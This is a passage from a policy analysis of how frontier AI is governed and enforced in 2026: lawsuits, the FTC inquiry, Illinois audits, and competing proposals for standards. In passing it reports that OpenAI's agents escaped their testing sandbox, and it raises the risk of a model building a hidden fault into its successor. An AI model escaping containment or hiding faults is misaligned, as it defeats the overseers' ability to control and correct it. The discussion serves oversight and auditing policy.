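### What general law adds to SB 53

Nothing in the caption cites SB 53, and NPR, Boone and Headwaters Wire report no claim under it. The state could still bring SB 53 in through the first of its two claims. The Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful" practices, so a plaintiff can often use a breach of another statute to prove a breach of this one. The older laws also give the state several things that SB 53 does not:

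| | SB 53 | Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance law |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the state prove? | That the company broke a listed duty, such as following its framework | An unlawful, unfair or misleading business practice | A substantial and unreasonable danger or harm to many people |
| Does the harm have to be catastrophic? | For most duties, the risk does | No | No |
| Do voluntary safety policies count? | Only under the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes, as statements to the public | They can show what the company knew |
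| Can a court order changes? | Not under the penalty clause | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $2,500 for each defendant | None, though the company may have to pay to remove the danger |

These differences may explain why Bonta relied on general law rather than SB 53. The worst known incident happened during testing, did not have to be reported under SB 53, and apparently did not break any specific rule in OpenAI's compliance framework. Under SB 53, the state would mainly have been arguing over missing documents.

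General law doesn't require developers to report regularly to the state, so officials usually have to learn of a problem from the news and then fight for the records. It also gives developers little guidance. For example, a company cannot look up how strong a sandbox must be to avoid nuisance liability, and may find out only when a judge rules years later.

Other states had already sued OpenAI under such laws, but over ChatGPT's effect on its users. Florida sued on 1 June 2026 for deceptive practices, negligence and public nuisance, among other claims, and asked for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's Office also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. By November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm they attributed to the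 chatbot.

California's suit applies the same kind of law at an earlier stage, to experiments on models not yet on sale. OpenAI may argue that consumer law protects people from misleading sales and has little to do with research. The state can reply that customers who trusted OpenAI's account of its testing were buying its other products at the time.

Companies have continued to make voluntary promises. NPR reports that the major developers have signed a nonbinding White House agreement to develop AI responsibly. If Bonta wins on the deception claim, such an agreement could still carry legal risk, because a state could quote it as another public statement that a company made and didn't follow.

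### The nonprofits' suit

Four days before California sued, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a much more ambitious case in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

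The nonprofits' first obstacle is establishing the right to sue. An attorney general can enforce the Unfair Competition Law on the public's behalf, but since 2004 a private plaintiff has had to show that it lost money or property because of the practice it is challenging, and fear of a catastrophe is not such a loss. The California Supreme Court made this easier for organisations in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), holding that an organisation can qualify if it diverted staff time and money to counter a practice that threatened its mission. The nonprofits would need to show spending of that kind, separate from the cost of the lawsuit.

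The remedy is a harder problem. Bonta is asking a judge to make one company test its models more safely after a specific accident, while the nonprofits want a judge to stop several companies from building a kind of product. The developers can argue that the legislature considered the same dangers when it passed SB 53 and chose to require disclosure, so a court should not impose a ban instead. They can also argue that a halt in California would leave developers elsewhere free to continue.

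The leaders' warnings are useful evidence that the companies take the danger seriously, but a warning about what AI might do in future does not prove that a particular company is breaking the law now. Also, if public warnings help plaintiffs win, company lawyers will advise executives to stop giving them.

In early December, the case was less than four weeks old, and no court had publicly ruled on whether it could go ahead. Even if the nonprofits lose their request for a halt, a judge could let part of the case continue and allow them to demand internal documents from all five companies.

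### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic as part of an inquiry it began over the summer. CBS News reported that the agency had asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. When it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, it said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Curi's report for Axios. Anthropic has said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs models.

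The FTC has no frontier AI statute to enforce, so it would have to prove deception or unfairness. In a deception case, which would resemble California's, the agency would compare what the companies told customers with what they did. To prove unfairness, it must show that a practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. People whose data sits on a hacked server cannot do much to avoid the injury. But the agency would have to show that the injury to them was substantial, and the best-known victim of the July hack was a company.

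Even a successful case would usually end in an order rather than an immediate fine. But such orders can last for many years and would give the federal government continuing legal authority over a developer's safety promises. As of early December, the FTC had not publicly accused either company of breaking the law.

### Has any company paid a penalty under a frontier AI law?

No penalty under the new AI safety laws was publicly known by early December 2026. California had announced no fines in the first eleven months of SB 53. The European Commission had sent information requests under the AI Act but had not fined anyone, and New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027. According to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026), a comprehensive federal bill was still before Congress in mid-November, although OpenAI and Anthropic both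 supported it.

The absence of fines is weak evidence that companies have obeyed these laws. The Commission had been able to fine developers for only four months, and investigations of large companies often take years. SB 53 had been in force for longer, but the only accusation about GPT-6 Astra that outsiders could check using public documents was less than three months old.

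## Who should write the standards, and who should check them?

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest frontier developers to hire independent auditors every year. The auditors will check each company's conduct against a framework the company wrote itself. Other proposals would have licensed private regulators, an expert body or the federal government write the standards. In November 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed new limits on the most capable models, but the companies disagreed about how to measure what a model can do.

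### Why the two jobs are separate

Suppose two developers each build a model that can break into a well-defended company network, and both sell it to anyone who will pay. The first developer's framework reserves such models for security firms it has vetted, while the second's promises only to "take appropriate measures". An honest auditor fails the first company after comparing its rule with its list of customers. The same auditor passes the second, because the minutes of a meeting show that its managers decided a warning in the terms of service was an appropriate measure.

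The two models are equally dangerous, but only the company that made the clearer promise faces consequences. If a legislature made audits compulsory and changed nothing else, that company's lawyers would probably advise it to copy the other's vaguer wording.

Even with a good standard, outsiders may never learn that a company has broken it if nobody checks. Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California would have to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions.

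### What Illinois requires

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. It made Illinois the third state with a frontier AI law and the first to require an independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Legislators in California and New York had removed audits from their own bills. In most other respects, the act closely follows those two states' laws, including their definitions and thresholds (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

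The audit duty applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits begin a year later. Each company must then hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance.

According to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to public agencies, the auditor checks whether the developer followed its own published framework and must have no financial interest in the developer. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted version of the report. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the results.

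Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which match New York's at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company that fails its audit might therefore worry more about publication than about the fine. The findings could also matter in other states. If a developer uses one framework to satisfy both Illinois and California, an Illinois auditor's report that the developer broke it would be useful evidence for California's attorney general.

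Such an audit could settle some accusations against OpenAI but not others. In September 2026 the Midas Project said OpenAI had not placed its new models in the risk tiers its compliance framework calls for. An auditor could check that in an afternoon by asking for the records. But an audit could not settle the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because the disputed rule is not in the compliance framework.

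A yearly audit is also slow compared with how often companies release models. OpenAI alone released GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in 2026. By the time an auditor found that a release had broken the rules, the developer might already have replaced the model. The audit would still help find persistent faults, such as a monitoring system that never worked properly.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the act as a move from companies' own reports to independent verification. That is accurate about who does the checking, but the company still chooses what the auditor verifies.

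### Can the auditors be independent?

A rule against financial interests can stop an auditor from owning shares in the company it audits, but the company still pays the auditor. In 2000, the year before it collapsed, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading.

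The problem could be worse in AI because auditors would have so few customers. If a specialist firm audited five frontier developers for similar fees, losing one would cost it a fifth of its income.

Anthropic proposed a partial remedy in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, each developer would hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from seeking out the most lenient one. Assignment is the more important part because a developer that cannot choose its auditor cannot reward a lenient one with another contract.

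Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a bill in Congress that would have the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, report every year on whether the organisations that verify AI companies are independent of the industry. The report would not remove a conflict of interest, but it could alert Congress to one before a scandal exposed it.

#### Access to the evidence

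An auditor who interviewed OpenAI's managers in June 2026 could have confirmed that the company tested its agents in a sandbox, but would have had to examine the test logs to have a chance of noticing that agents were already getting out of it.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit founded by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, works on this problem. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors need deep, secure access to information that companies do not publish. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels", ranging from a time-limited examination of a system to continuous checks using methods designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors.

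With the levels, readers would know how much to rely on an audit. Without them, a company could advertise itself as "independently audited" whether the auditor had a week of interviews or a year of unrestricted access. Illinois does set rules on access, reporting and record-keeping for its audits, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. How well those rules work will depend partly on what a company may withhold as a trade secret, and on whether the auditor discloses in the public summary that something was withheld.

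#### A shortage of auditors

Few people know how to test a frontier model, and the companies being tested employ many of them. For example, by the time the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* in November 2026, one of the paper's thirteen authors had moved to Anthropic and another to the California office that receives incident reports. An adviser, Dean Ball, had joined OpenAI.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology criticises a proposed federal framework for relying on private assessors who would have to start from nothing. It argues that, with only about five frontier developers to cover, government assessors could be quicker and more independent. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests models under voluntary agreements, so the government would not be starting from scratch.

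Government testers can also run short of staff. Under the framework the institute reviewed, CAISI would have to evaluate every frontier model before release, but the developer could release the model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. If CAISI were understaffed, it would miss deadlines, and the compulsory test would gradually become a fixed waiting period.

Illinois gave the industry about eighteen months between the signing and the first audits. California's abandoned plan would have allowed until 2030. But waiting for the profession to mature also slows its development, because auditors learn by auditing, and few firms will train staff for a service that nobody has to buy.

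#### Carnegie's advice

In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues support SB 53's division of labour between companies and the state, but want the state to do its part better. They advise California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI, make sure the state learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

They also point to a less obvious choice about how detailed a company's framework has to be. If a state required developers to name the safeguard for each risk tier, they would still choose the safeguard, but they could no longer just write "appropriate measures", and an auditor would have something to check. This would help considerably with the problem of empty standards in the "trust but verify" approach, although a company could still choose a weak safeguard and describe it in great detail.

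### Who should write the standard?

Writing a safety standard involves both technical questions and a question about fairness. Specialists should decide how to build a realistic practice network, or how many attempts a model should get at breaking into it. But engineers have no special authority to decide how much danger the public should accept so that a company can sell its product. The arguments for each possible author are strongest on one kind of question and tend to be weaker on the other.

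#### The companies

The case for letting companies write the rules starts from Dean Ball's point that the technology changes too fast for legislators. A company can correct a mistake in its own framework within weeks, while a mistaken statute binds everyone until the legislature returns to the subject. Having several frameworks also lets people compare the companies' methods. CSIS says that the laws on safety frameworks came out of governments and companies influencing each other. Legislators would have had less to work with if no company had written a framework first.

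The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft law in Ball (2025), would hold companies accountable through compulsory transparency and the common law, which lets people sue a company whose carelessness harmed them. A three-year national "learning period" would hold off a patchwork of precautionary rules. Courts would then work out what reasonable care means from real cases.

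That is a sensible way to regulate frequent accidents that do limited damage. It is much less suited to catastrophes, because the first case would come after the first catastrophe, and the damage could exceed the company's assets. Ball's argument is also stronger for testing methods than for acceptable risk, because a company that sets its own risk limit keeps the revenue from setting it high, while other people bear most of the danger.

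#### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a middle course in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would choose an outcome, such as a maximum acceptable chance that a model enables a major cyberattack. Private firms would design rules and tests to achieve that outcome, and apply for a licence. Every developer would have to hire a licensed firm and obey its rules. The government would monitor the results and take away the licence of any firm whose customers failed to achieve the outcome.

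This arrangement lets elected officials decide how much risk is acceptable and gives the technical questions to people who can work on them full time. Private regulators could pay enough to recruit engineers from the developers, and they could change a test in weeks. A regulator that found a cheaper way to reach the same level of safety would win customers.

A private regulator would also win customers by being lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. The scheme therefore depends on the government noticing when a regulator is lenient. Officials can easily measure some outcomes, such as how often a filter fails, but they cannot wait for an engineered pandemic to learn that a regulator was too lax. They would need to judge regulators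 by their methods as well as their results, which would return to the government some of the technical work it had hoped to delegate.

The FRONTIER Act would have licensed private bodies do the checking. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, describes three tiers of developer. Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to report on models and incidents. "Large" developers, those with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to publish a framework and undergo a yearly audit. "Very large" developers, about five companies with at least $5 billion and $10 billion on the same measures, would have to retain a licensed organisation to assess them continuously.

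#### An expert body

In American accounting, one organisation writes the standards and others check that companies follow them. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body of experts, writes the rules for company accounts. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, recognises those rules and can punish companies that break them. Accounting firms audit the accounts. After the Enron scandal, Congress created another body to inspect the accounting firms.

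An AI standards board could similarly define a "well-defended network" and specify how to test for one. Companies' results would then be comparable, and a developer could not avoid the requirement by wording its commitment more vaguely than a competitor's. The board could update the test every few months without a legislative vote.

Accountants measure everything in money and have centuries of practice, advantages that AI evaluators lack. Nobody can yet add a model's skill in biology to its tendency to deceive and get a meaningful total. The EU's experience also suggests caution, because the independent experts who drafted its Code of Practice still left each company to define acceptable risk.

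#### The government

More than a dozen organisations, including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Future of Life Institute, want the government to set the standards itself. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, they argued that "tech companies cannot be allowed to set their own rules" on safety. They asked for binding federal standards, compulsory independent audits and freedom for states to go further.

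The best argument for having governments set the standards is that the public bears the risk and can vote out a government that accepts too much of it. A law also binds every developer at once, which addresses the companies' complaint that careful developers fall behind less careful competitors.

A government also does not have to write every technical detail. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care, which generally means a duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Such a duty does not go out of date when testing methods improve, but it leaves a company unsure which precautions are enough until a regulator or a court decides.

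The draft would also let the government block models and would override state AI laws. The letter's signatories oppose giving up state laws in exchange for stronger federal rules. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's June proposal would let federal rules override state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strict.

Ball objected to an earlier Senate bill that would have required developers to satisfy an Energy Department programme before release or pay $1 million a day. He called it "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI" (quoted in Reason, 2025). His concern is reasonable even if one doesn't share his optimism about companies. In 2026 the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models offline with a letter, and the Pentagon penalised the same company for refusing its contract terms. Officials with the power to stop dangerous models may be tempted to use it against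 companies they dislike. A law could reduce that risk by requiring written reasons, a published standard and quick review by a court.

The FRONTIER Act has some of these protections. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model, including its use inside the company, if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it.

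### Three proposals from autumn 2026

The chief executive of Anthropic, the two most senior leaders of OpenAI and a pair of Democratic senators each proposed a way to control the most capable models. Their plans differ most in who would make the final decision.

| Proposal | Who would decide? | On what evidence? | With what penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | The government | Compulsory risk assessments, outside tests and evaluators inside the company | The government could block a training run |
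| Sam Altman and Greg Brockman | The developers, by agreement | A measure of capability, perhaps perplexity, and a demonstration of adequate safeguards | None in law, unless a government adopted the limits |
| Brian Schatz and Mark Warner | The federal government, with a new safety board | Safety tests, and access to the model before release | Legal penalties; an earlier Warner bill set a minimum of $100,000 a day |

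#### Amodei: outside evaluators and a waiting period

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei asked for compulsory tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Anthropic's accompanying proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would have an independent evaluator publish a review of each developer's tests and risk reports.

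Amodei went further in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing that evaluators work inside the companies and that the government be able to block risky training as well as risky releases. A developer that built a much stronger model would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei does not want a general pause, and the company could presumably continue its research with older models in the meantime.

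The plan suits the incidents of July 2026 better than a test before release would, because OpenAI's agents escaped while the company was still testing them. An evaluator working inside the company might have seen the warnings. The waiting period addresses the related danger that a model with a hidden fault could build it into its successor before anyone found it.

Evaluators' independence depends largely on who employs them and whether they can go to the government without the company's permission. If the company can dismiss them, they are in much the same position as its own safety staff.

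Blocking a training run would cost a developer far more than any fine in the state laws. But someone has to decide when a model is "much stronger" than the last one, and the companies have not agreed on how to tell.

#### Altman and Brockman: limits measured by perplexity

On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

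Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For each word, the tester records the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. For a text of N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model gives the first of two words a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a perplexity that developers agreed not to go below without extra safeguards.

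A yardstick like this is attractive because developers can calculate it during training, before a model can do anything useful or dangerous, and because it produces one number that does not depend on someone's judgement of what counts as "meaningful assistance" to a terrorist.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, for instance by making a model slightly worse at predicting the test's texts. Kaplan also warned that a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving rewards. Such training can make a model much better at cyberattacks without making it better at predicting text.

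These objections are serious enough that perplexity should not be the only measure. A sudden fall in perplexity might still be a reason to require more tests from the developer. Both companies also have an interest in which measure is chosen, because each would prefer one that puts its own models further from the limit.

According to Kaplan's post, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That is the threshold in California's law, and Illinois closely followed California's thresholds. If the statutes count operations the same way Kaplan does, many of the duties attached to a "frontier model" do not apply to some of the best models in the world. The number went out of date within about a year, which seems to support Ball's argument about fast change. But this is a reason not to fix the number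 in a statute, and an agency with the power to update it could solve the problem without leaving the matter to the companies.

An agreement between developers would also need someone to enforce it. A company that broke the limit would face criticism from its competitors, as it does now. Competition law could be an obstacle too. It restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products, so the companies might need the government's permission even for a voluntary scheme.

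#### Schatz and Warner: a federal safety board

Senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September, according to *Warner says AI safety can't wait* (Belmore, 2026). The bill would require companies to test new models for safety and security before release. It would also create an AI safety board under the Commerce Department and make developers share new models with the federal government before the public gets them, according to *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026). Schatz argued that companies should not regulate themselves.

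This would make compulsory much of what CAISI now does by agreement. A permanent board could also build expertise and revise its standards as models change, which Congress cannot easily do. The board's independence would be a concern, because the president can fire the head of the department it would sit under, and that department had used export controls against Anthropic three months earlier.

Warner's earlier bill indicates what penalties the senators might consider adequate. It would have given the National Security Agency at least 21 days with a model before release, and fined companies that did not comply at least $100,000 for every day the model stayed available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in less than three minutes. The minimum fine alone would not deter such a company, but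 the daily fine could be higher, and the total would grow until the company withdrew the model.

On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass the new bill by unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026). The attempt put the senators' demand on record but did not show how many of their colleagues would have voted for the bill.
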